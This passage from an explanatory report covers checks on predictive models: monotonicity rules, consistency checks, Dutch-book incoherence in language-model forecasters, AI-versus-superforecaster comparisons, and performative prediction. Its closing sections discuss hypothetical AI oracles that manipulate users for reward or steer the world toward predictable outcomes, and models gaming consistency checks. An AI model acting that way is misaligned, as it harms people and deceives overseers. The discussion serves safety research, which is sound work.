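Some ethical principles are also about the direction in which an output should move. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, consider two: do not penalise people for good attributes, and favour the less fortunate. For a score *f* that helps someone get a benefit, a feature *z* that should count in their favour, and all other features *x*, the rule is

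*f*(*x*, *z* + δ) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every δ > 0.

Researchers trained several models to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from their college grades and law school admission test scores. Even with 19,064 training examples and only two inputs, a neural network rated a student with a test score of 15 higher with a grade average of 2.7 than with 3.5. It also rated a student with a grade average of 2.5 higher with a test score of 10 than with 15. If a law school used this model for admissions, some applicants would be less likely to get in because they had earned higher grades or test scores.

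A model with both constraints was 94.97% accurate on test data, compared with 94.89% for both the neural network and the same type of model without the constraints. Accuracy is not very informative here because about 95% of the students in this dataset passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do about as well.

Wang and Gupta suggest other rules of the same form. A longer parking violation should not bring a lower fine, working more hours should not lower a babysitter's recommended pay, and a longer wait should not lower a patient's priority in an emergency room. Other shapes can express other values. A model ignores a feature if its output must stay constant as that feature changes, and concavity can express diminishing returns.

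All these rules hold only when everything else is equal, so they guarantee little about averages. In this invented example, two states decide which schools to fund, and each of them favours poorer schools:

| | Poorer schools funded | Richer schools funded |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| State B | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both states | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) |

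Richer schools get funding nearly twice as often overall, because most of them are in the generous state. Wang and Gupta prove that richer schools' funding rate can be at most *C* times that of poorer schools, where *C* is the largest ratio between the two groups' shares in any one state. Here *C* is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the bound is too loose to be useful. They also prove that replacing a model with the nearest one that obeys the rule cannot make this kind of gap worse on average. Conversely, a model with equal averages for the two groups may still penalise poorer schools in every state but one. Anyone who cares about both individuals and groups therefore has to check both.

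Requiring a score to rise or fall with a feature also doesn't specify how much that feature should count. If one rule gives priority to sicker patients and another to those who have waited longer, the rules don't determine whether a very sick patient who has just arrived should go before a less sick one who has waited three hours. The model's ranking of those two patients will depend on its data. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) adds that rules often conflict and have exceptions, and that engineers can find their safety constraints impossible to satisfy together. Monotonicity rules can always be satisfied together, because a model that gives every case the same score satisfies all of them. But if one group of experts wants a score never to fall with age and another wants it never to rise, the only way to satisfy both is to ignore age.

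### When the rule and the data disagree

If a constraint makes a model less accurate, the constraint may be wrong. The power plant is a possible case, since its squared error rose by 59%. Engineers may know that output tends to be lower when vacuum is higher, but the constraint requires that output not rise with vacuum even when air temperature and everything else stay fixed. If vacuum is high mainly on hot days, and heat rather than vacuum lowers the output, the constraint can be false even though the engineers' observation is true.

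But a loss of accuracy can also mean that the rule is right and the labels are wrong. Wang and Gupta illustrate this with a model that scores résumés by years of experience. Past recruiters discriminated against older applicants, so the most experienced people have low scores in the data. A rule that experience must never count against anyone will make the model less accurate on test data, because the test data contains the same discrimination.

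The rule and the data may also describe different quantities. Doctors would presumably agree that asthma never lowers a patient's risk of dying of pneumonia. In the earlier example, however, 6.5% of patients with asthma died, compared with 9.4% of the others, because doctors had sent most of those with asthma to intensive care. A model constrained to follow the rule would predict 7.95% for both groups. This is wrong for deaths under current practice, and much further from the risks without intensive care, which were 20% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. The rule was true of the risks without intensive care, so the remedy is to make those the model's target.

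Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A developer can add the rules one at a time, find the cases where each rule changes the predictions most, and ask experts how the labels in those cases came about, what treatment the patients received, and whether the rule has exceptions. Experts can answer these questions from general knowledge, so this is a better use of them than asking them to choose between two models' predictions for one patient, a task the clinicians in the prostate cancer study also did.

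One of the nine prostate cancer rules probably needs an exception. A high PSA is usually a bad sign, but some of the most aggressive prostate tumours release very little of it. For a patient with a high Gleason grade, a very low PSA can therefore mean a worse outlook than a moderate one, and the PSA rule prevents the model from learning this. Such patients are rare enough that an AUC of 0.77 could stay the same whether the model is right or wrong about them. The developers could apply the rule only to patients with lower Gleason grades, if a clinician told them about the exception.

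## What can be checked before the outcomes are known?

A consistency check tests whether a model's related outputs obey a rule that connects them, and people can run one before they know any outcomes. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%. This rule has no exceptions, unlike the rule about PSA and cancer survival, which has one that only a clinician would know. Consistency checks find some errors early and with little effort, but a model can pass all of them even if all its predictions are wrong.

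### Testing software without an answer key

Software testers call a way to find the correct output for a given input an "oracle". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output, which people usually can't do for risk scores.

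In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a program's outputs against each other when they are hard to check individually. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from A to B on a large map is 34 kilometres. This would be very hard to confirm directly, but a tester can run the program again on related inputs. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from B to A must also be 34 kilometres. If the route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to 34 kilometres. A program that returns 34 kilometres in one direction and 31 in the other contains an error, and both figures may be wrong.

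Chen and colleagues designed each test to catch a likely mistake. A program that updates its distances incorrectly halfway through a search will probably make a different error when it starts from the other end. Both tests would miss other mistakes, such as doubling every distance.

Seca (2021) points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that data take the place of the oracle in machine learning, but the data can be wrong. Seca lists 21 relations that testers have used instead. For example, they add a column with the same value for everyone, retrain the model and check whether its predictions change. Some relations are necessary properties of the algorithm, so a violation means that the software has a bug. Others, such as the rule that predicted survival must not rise with cancer stage, are only what users expect, and a violation means that the model differs from their expectations.

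### Chess positions that should be worth the same

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to models that may be better than any human judge. Their general scheme for a model *f* is

if *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) holds, then *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …) must hold.

*P* is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, and *Q* is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. If the outputs violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a football team can win the World Cup only if it survives the group stage, so a model that gives the team a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

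Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that played far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). Few people could say whether 0.3 is the right rating for a position, but even a beginner can tell that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For instance, if a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating the board by 90 degrees should not change its rating.

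| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

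Most of these differences were too small to matter, and the boards without pawns were artificial and rarely occur in master games. But in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), the engine was badly wrong at least once. In one position from a real game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, the engine put Black's chance at 0%.

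These results are now old, and even at the time, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 when the engine searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating. But deliberately looking for failures uncovered more of them. When a program evolved positions to make the ratings disagree, the share of differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%. A model that passes thousands of randomly chosen checks may therefore still have serious faults that a deliberate search would find.

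The same method works for decisions about people. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and had the model decide again. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which is a mistake whether or not the suspect would have reoffended.

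### Betting against a forecaster

A set of probability forecasts is coherent if some single probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce all of them. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

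*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model that forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last number should equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833.

Suppose anyone can buy or sell tickets at these prices, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. A bettor who buys one ticket on each narrow range for a total of $0.7833 and sells one on the wide range for $0.8167 is $0.0334 ahead before any ticket pays out.

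| Return on the next day | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | $1 | $1 | $0.0334 |
| Anywhere else | $0 | $0 | $0.0334 |

Dividing by the three tickets gives a guaranteed profit of $0.01113 per ticket. Andrews and Sarkar use this figure as their measure of incoherence. In general, it is

max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)],

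where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes *b*ᵢ, which are negative for tickets sold and whose sizes may add up to at most 1. A computer can find the best stakes exactly, even for hundreds of events.

The measure can also be defined without bets, as the smallest amount by which one must let each probability move to make them all coherent. In the example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by about 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by the same amount makes them coherent.

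This helps explain why the theorem is true. If a single distribution produces all the probabilities, each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every outcome. Conversely, if no bettor can guarantee a profit, the probabilities don't have to move at all, so they are already coherent.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

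*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares consistency with accuracy for forecasters built on eight language models. It uses 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The researchers built groups of related questions from these for ten consistency checks.

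They measured each violation by a variant of the guaranteed profit in which the same gap counts for more near 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, the measure is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6 and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1.

The table shows how strongly violations of some of the checks correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

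| Check | What must hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but some of the others were of little use. Better models also tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for the ten checks together. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. There were also few forecasters, so some of the differences between checks may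 be due to chance.

Even if inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. The model became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 in 2023 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large differences between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

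An example shows why the correction improves accuracy so little. Suppose a model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, and the program changes these to 0.45 and 0.55. The two squared errors then add up to 0.605 instead of 0.61 if the event happens, and to 0.405 instead of 0.41 if it doesn't. The correction lowers the combined error by 0.005 either way, but the squared error on the original question alone rises from 0.25 to about 0.30 if the event happens. A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything about the world, since one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

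### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested more recent models on many more forecasts. They gave 15 language models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. The models then forecast every event that can be made by combining those ranges, except the impossible event and the certain one, which leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users had sent it. Across many variations, the study collected 365,100 forecasts for 100 combinations of stock and day in late 2025.

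The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For the Mistral model, at least one probability in a typical set would have had to move by about 20 percentage points. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit, but only 32 in Brier score. Brier scores depend partly on luck, because a good forecast can precede an unlikely outcome, while the guaranteed profit doesn't depend on outcomes. A developer choosing between two models can therefore get some evidence about which is more accurate from a few hundred related questions, long before enough outcomes are known to compare their Brier scores.

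Coherence may predict accuracy less well for other kinds of questions. A stock's next-day return is so hard to forecast that sensible use of past frequencies is probably close to the best anyone can do, so a model that does this consistently will rank high on both coherence and accuracy. Forecasting wars or elections requires knowledge that no consistency check tests.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that small changes to a question could make the answers much less coherent. They added irrelevant notes from the user to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful were a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and one that the user felt optimistic, but even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. A real news headline about the company also made the forecasts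 less coherent, although it might have been useful.

When all 14 events were included in one question, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, writes that AI systems "now understand probabilities add to 100%" (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). That may well be true when a system gives the probabilities together, but two users who ask related questions separately can still get inconsistent answers. To find such errors, a tester also has to ask the questions separately.

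### When AI forecasts as well as the best people

Consistency checks have become more important because there may soon be no human forecasters better than AI to compare it with. The main comparison between the two is ForecastBench, in which AI systems forecast yes-or-no questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from public data such as stock prices. ForecastBench compares the AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions.

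The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best AI by 0.017 on the Brier score, and it expected parity around November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

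Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with the humans. The company also argues that many of the questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, are unlike the novel political problems its clients bring.

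Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the recent market price that ForecastBench shows entrants for each market question. Its paper *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate, while none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test was slightly unfair to all of them because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while entrants saw one from ten days earlier. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so copying alone cannot explain why Cassi's system matched them.

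The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. A live comparison on Metaculus partly addresses the complaint that the human forecasts are old. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. People still took the top four individual places. Rough parity on ordinary short-term questions is therefore well supported, even without ForecastBench.

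Such parity is weaker evidence of performance on questions that take decades to resolve, or never do. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI, though successful with ordinary questions, has yet to be shown to succeed with conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, nobody will learn how good the forecast was. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

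A tester can check the consistency of all these forecasts today. The conditional check needs only three numbers: the chance that the Democrats win, the chance of a crash if they do, and the chance that both happen. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar measured how coherent forecasts of stock returns were for periods up to ten years ahead.

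### What the checks cannot find

A coherent forecaster can be entirely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor could make a Dutch book against these forecasts, but anyone who bet against them would almost certainly get rich. The algorithm that used medical costs in place of health could also have passed many consistency checks while underestimating how ill Black patients were.

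A failed consistency check shows that at least one prediction is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a hospital has one model for five-year survival and another for ten-year survival, and they give the same patient probabilities of 0.62 and 0.66. Nobody can survive ten years without surviving five, so the ten-year probability can't be the higher one. The hospital could pass the check by either lowering the ten-year figure to 0.62 or raising the five-year figure to 0.66. To find out which model to repair, it needs outcomes from past patients or a doctor who can see what one of the models has missed.

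Some apparent violations are mistakes in the check. The chances of a Democratic and a Republican win can correctly add up to 98%, because someone else might win. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to write some of their paraphrases and checked them by hand, but they acknowledge that some may have changed the meaning of the question.

Developers may also be tempted to train models to pass these checks. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, which would be easy to compute because it requires no outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could then learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, as their own program did. A developer who trains on some checks should at least reserve others for testing and compare accuracy on resolved questions.

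Finally, the checks assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Fluri and colleagues note that their method does not suit predictions that influence their own outcomes, because announcing any one of several different forecasts might make it come true.

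## What if a prediction changes what it predicts?

Publishing or acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to that road and congest it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and shows it first, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Researchers call such predictions performative. Low error is then weaker evidence that a model is good, because a forecast can come true because of the harm it causes, and a model can reduce its error by making the world easier to predict.

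### Stable and optimal models

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any widely read economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

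Suppose voters like to back a winner, so publishing a probability *p* that a candidate will win makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0 is too low because it makes the chance 0.2, and a forecast of 1 is too high because it makes the chance 0.8. The forecast and the true chance must match somewhere in between, and they do at 0.5.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to trained models. They write *D*(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model with parameters θ, and they distinguish two ways for a model to be best:

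- A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data would give the same model again.
- An optimal model has the lowest average loss when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over θ, where ℓ is the loss and the cases *Z* are drawn from *D*(θ*). It is optimal if it minimises the same expression with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ), so the data change with the model.

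In the election example, the two are far apart:

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The expected score is 0.25 − 0.2(*p* − 0.5)², so the only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected score. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the score. But it also makes the election more one-sided, which lowers the part of the score due to chance from 0.25 to 0.16. A system that minimised its expected score while taking its own influence into account would therefore announce 0 or 1.

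Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss, which they call learning (fitting the existing data better) and steering (changing the data). A forecast of 0 would have a loss of 0.50 on data that arose under a forecast of 0.5, so learning alone would never lead to it. Steering the voters lowers that loss by 0.30, to 0.20.

### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If the first published forecast is 0.9, the candidate's chance becomes 0.74. A model retrained on many such elections would then forecast 0.74, which would change the chance to 0.644. Retraining again would give a forecast of 0.644 and a chance of 0.586. Each round moves the forecast 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

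Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. For squared error in the election example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which holds because ε is 0.6.

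Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 0.5 and crowd onto it whenever the chance is lower. A forecast of 1 leads to a clear road, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which leads to a jam, and the forecasts alternate forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because many decisions depend on whether a prediction is above a cutoff.

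Researchers often aim for a stable model even when they would like an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that stability is easier to certify and that the main methods for reaching it require only retraining. To find an optimal model, a developer has to know how people would respond to models nobody has used yet. But a stable model isn't necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

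### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honest probabilities only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that do affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it equals the probability that the forecaster would give the event after publishing the forecast.

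Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score differs from the honest one. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *p* makes the chance of an event 0.24 + 0.2*p*. The honest forecast is 0.3, because publishing it makes the chance 0.3. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. Publishing 0.233 instead makes the chance 0.287 and lowers the expected score to 0.207.

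Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some pattern of influence. For yes-or-no events, a rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, provided the influence is bounded. But such a rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true distribution by an average of 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared differences). These cases were random mathematical examples, so they show that the problem is not rare, but they don't show how large it is for real forecasts.

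An honest forecast can also do harm. In the paper's example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecast probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct once published. The expected Brier score of an accurate forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score doesn't favor 0.1 over 0.9, even though the bank will probably survive if 0.1 is published. Retraining doesn't help either, because the result depends on the starting forecast. With the paper's response curve, retraining moves a model from 0.55 down to 0.1, but from 0.65 up to 0.9.

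Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, and in a computationally feasible way, no matter how the predictions influence people. He also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

### Medical models that look better as patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in a hospital. The hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and continues treating only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment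 from the patients who were benefiting from it.

The table gives invented numbers for this example and a second one, in which doctors start giving a drug to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack. Each hospital has 100 patients in each group.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer: survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Cancer: survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
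| Cancer model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Heart: attacks, low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
| Heart: attacks, high-risk patients | 30% | 15% |
| Heart model's AUC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Using the cancer model causes 20 deaths, but its AUC rises because the patients it ranked lower now die more often. Using the heart model prevents 15 heart attacks, but its AUC falls because the two groups have become more alike. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the harmful one and might withdraw the other.

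A calibration check would reveal a change, since the cancer model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 0.4 chance of survival and only 20% of them survive. But retraining, the usual remedy, would hide the harm. The new model would forecast 0.2 for these patients, and its forecasts would be calibrated because the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

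Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it, its use hasn't changed outcomes. Either doctors gave the same treatment as before, or they changed it only for patients on whom it has no effect. Good calibration after deployment therefore doesn't prove that a model helps patients.

These theorems cover a simple situation in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors who previously treated everyone or no one now follow a cutoff. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. The work does not include a real hospital where this happened, and one would be hard to recognise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a disappointing AUC in use, like that of Epic's sepsis tool, may mean that a model works badly in new hospitals or that staff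 acted on its warnings and saved patients.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds a hypothetical case in which the error could last. Suppose doctors offer ECMO, a machine that supplies the blood with oxygen outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts people who have had a stem-cell transplant below 10%, they won't be offered ECMO and more of them will die. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, there will be no data to show it, because none of them receive it.

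One remedy is to train the model to predict the outcome each patient would have under a given treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test of an existing model is a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compares how their patients fare. The Colorado child-protection trial used a similar design with households. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also say that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would not reveal this kind of harm.

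### Answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers met the same problem when they considered "oracles", hypothetical powerful AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can't move objects or spend money, but its answers can still influence people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that the system would manipulate its users if doing so brought it more reward, and they propose a way to remove the reward for manipulation.

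Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random device decides whether anyone may read it.
2. Usually people read it, but the oracle receives a reward of zero whatever happens next.
3. Occasionally the device hides the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The system can receive a reward only for forecasts that nobody has read, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

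This removes the incentive to steer but not the inaccuracy. Suppose the candidate in the election example has a 0.3 chance if no forecast appears. The oracle will forecast 0.3, and once voters read this, the chance becomes 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same inaccuracy in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, where a published prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden, but not when investors could see them.

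The gap between the forecast and the outcome is an advantage for warnings, but an error for an election forecast or a patient's prognosis. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes the forecast will turn out wrong.

The design has other drawbacks. People must actually leave some questions unanswered, and they can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be forecasting a world that the second influences. The automatic scoring system also has to be secure against tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

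Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as company names. This limits how the oracle could influence its readers, but people do read the scored answers, so naming a company can still raise its share price and make the answer correct.

### Would a predictor trained on old data steer?

An ordinary survival model learns from past patient records. Its forecasts during training cannot change whether those patients died, so training does not reward the model for influencing outcomes. The same is true of the language models that Turtel and colleagues trained on questions whose outcomes were already fixed.

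The incentive returns if developers select models by their results after deployment. Suppose that, under the same conditions as in the election example, a polling company publishes forecasts of 0.5 in some districts and 0 in others, then keeps the version with the lower Brier score. It will keep the forecast of 0, which scores 0.20 instead of 0.25. The company's selection favors that forecast because of its effect on voters, even if neither version represents that effect internally.

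Large models that can reason about their own place in the world raise a harder question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, examines whether people could safely use a very capable language model as a pure predictor. Users would give the model an observation, such as the opening of a research paper, and have it predict the rest. The paper argues that training a model to be such a predictor is the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, because accurate prediction is a simple objective.

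But training on old data does not determine what such a model would do once its predictions matter. The model's predictions never influenced its training data, so training rewarded it neither for considering its influence nor for ignoring it. It might look for predictions that would come true once people read them, and choose the one most certain to do so. If investors trade on its forecasts, for example, it could cause a fall in share prices by predicting one. The paper raises the concern that this favours highly predictable worlds, and notes that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". This is a conjecture about how future models would generalise, not a report of observed behaviour.

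Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep a prediction from changing what it predicts. Users could ask about a world where a random device has stopped anyone from reading the prediction, as with the counterfactual oracle, but other AI systems in that world might still guess the prediction and act on it. Users could ask only about the past, but the model might then take its own existence into account and predict events that lead to it. Developers could aim for a model that never considers the effects of its predictions, but nobody knows how to ensure that training produces one. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about asking about worlds that contain no powerful AI.

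That raises a second danger, because an unusual request may suggest that an AI is involved. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability that there is a hostile AI that would fake whatever the user describes, and a 0.1% probability that the same observation would occur if there is no such AI. Given the observation, the probability that the hostile AI produced it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%. The model would then mostly predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is safe to ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced.

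The paper describes language models as predictors that infer the hidden state of the world from text. A commenter on its forum version objected that this picture was "extremely strong". The reply was that it is only a way of thinking about the models, not a claim about how they work inside. Their inner workings matter to the argument because a model that only imitates patterns in text might never reason about its own influence.

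### The case for a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes training a predictor in a way that gives it no reason to steer events. He and his colleagues introduced this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They would use it for research and to check other AI systems' actions before those systems carry them out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument.

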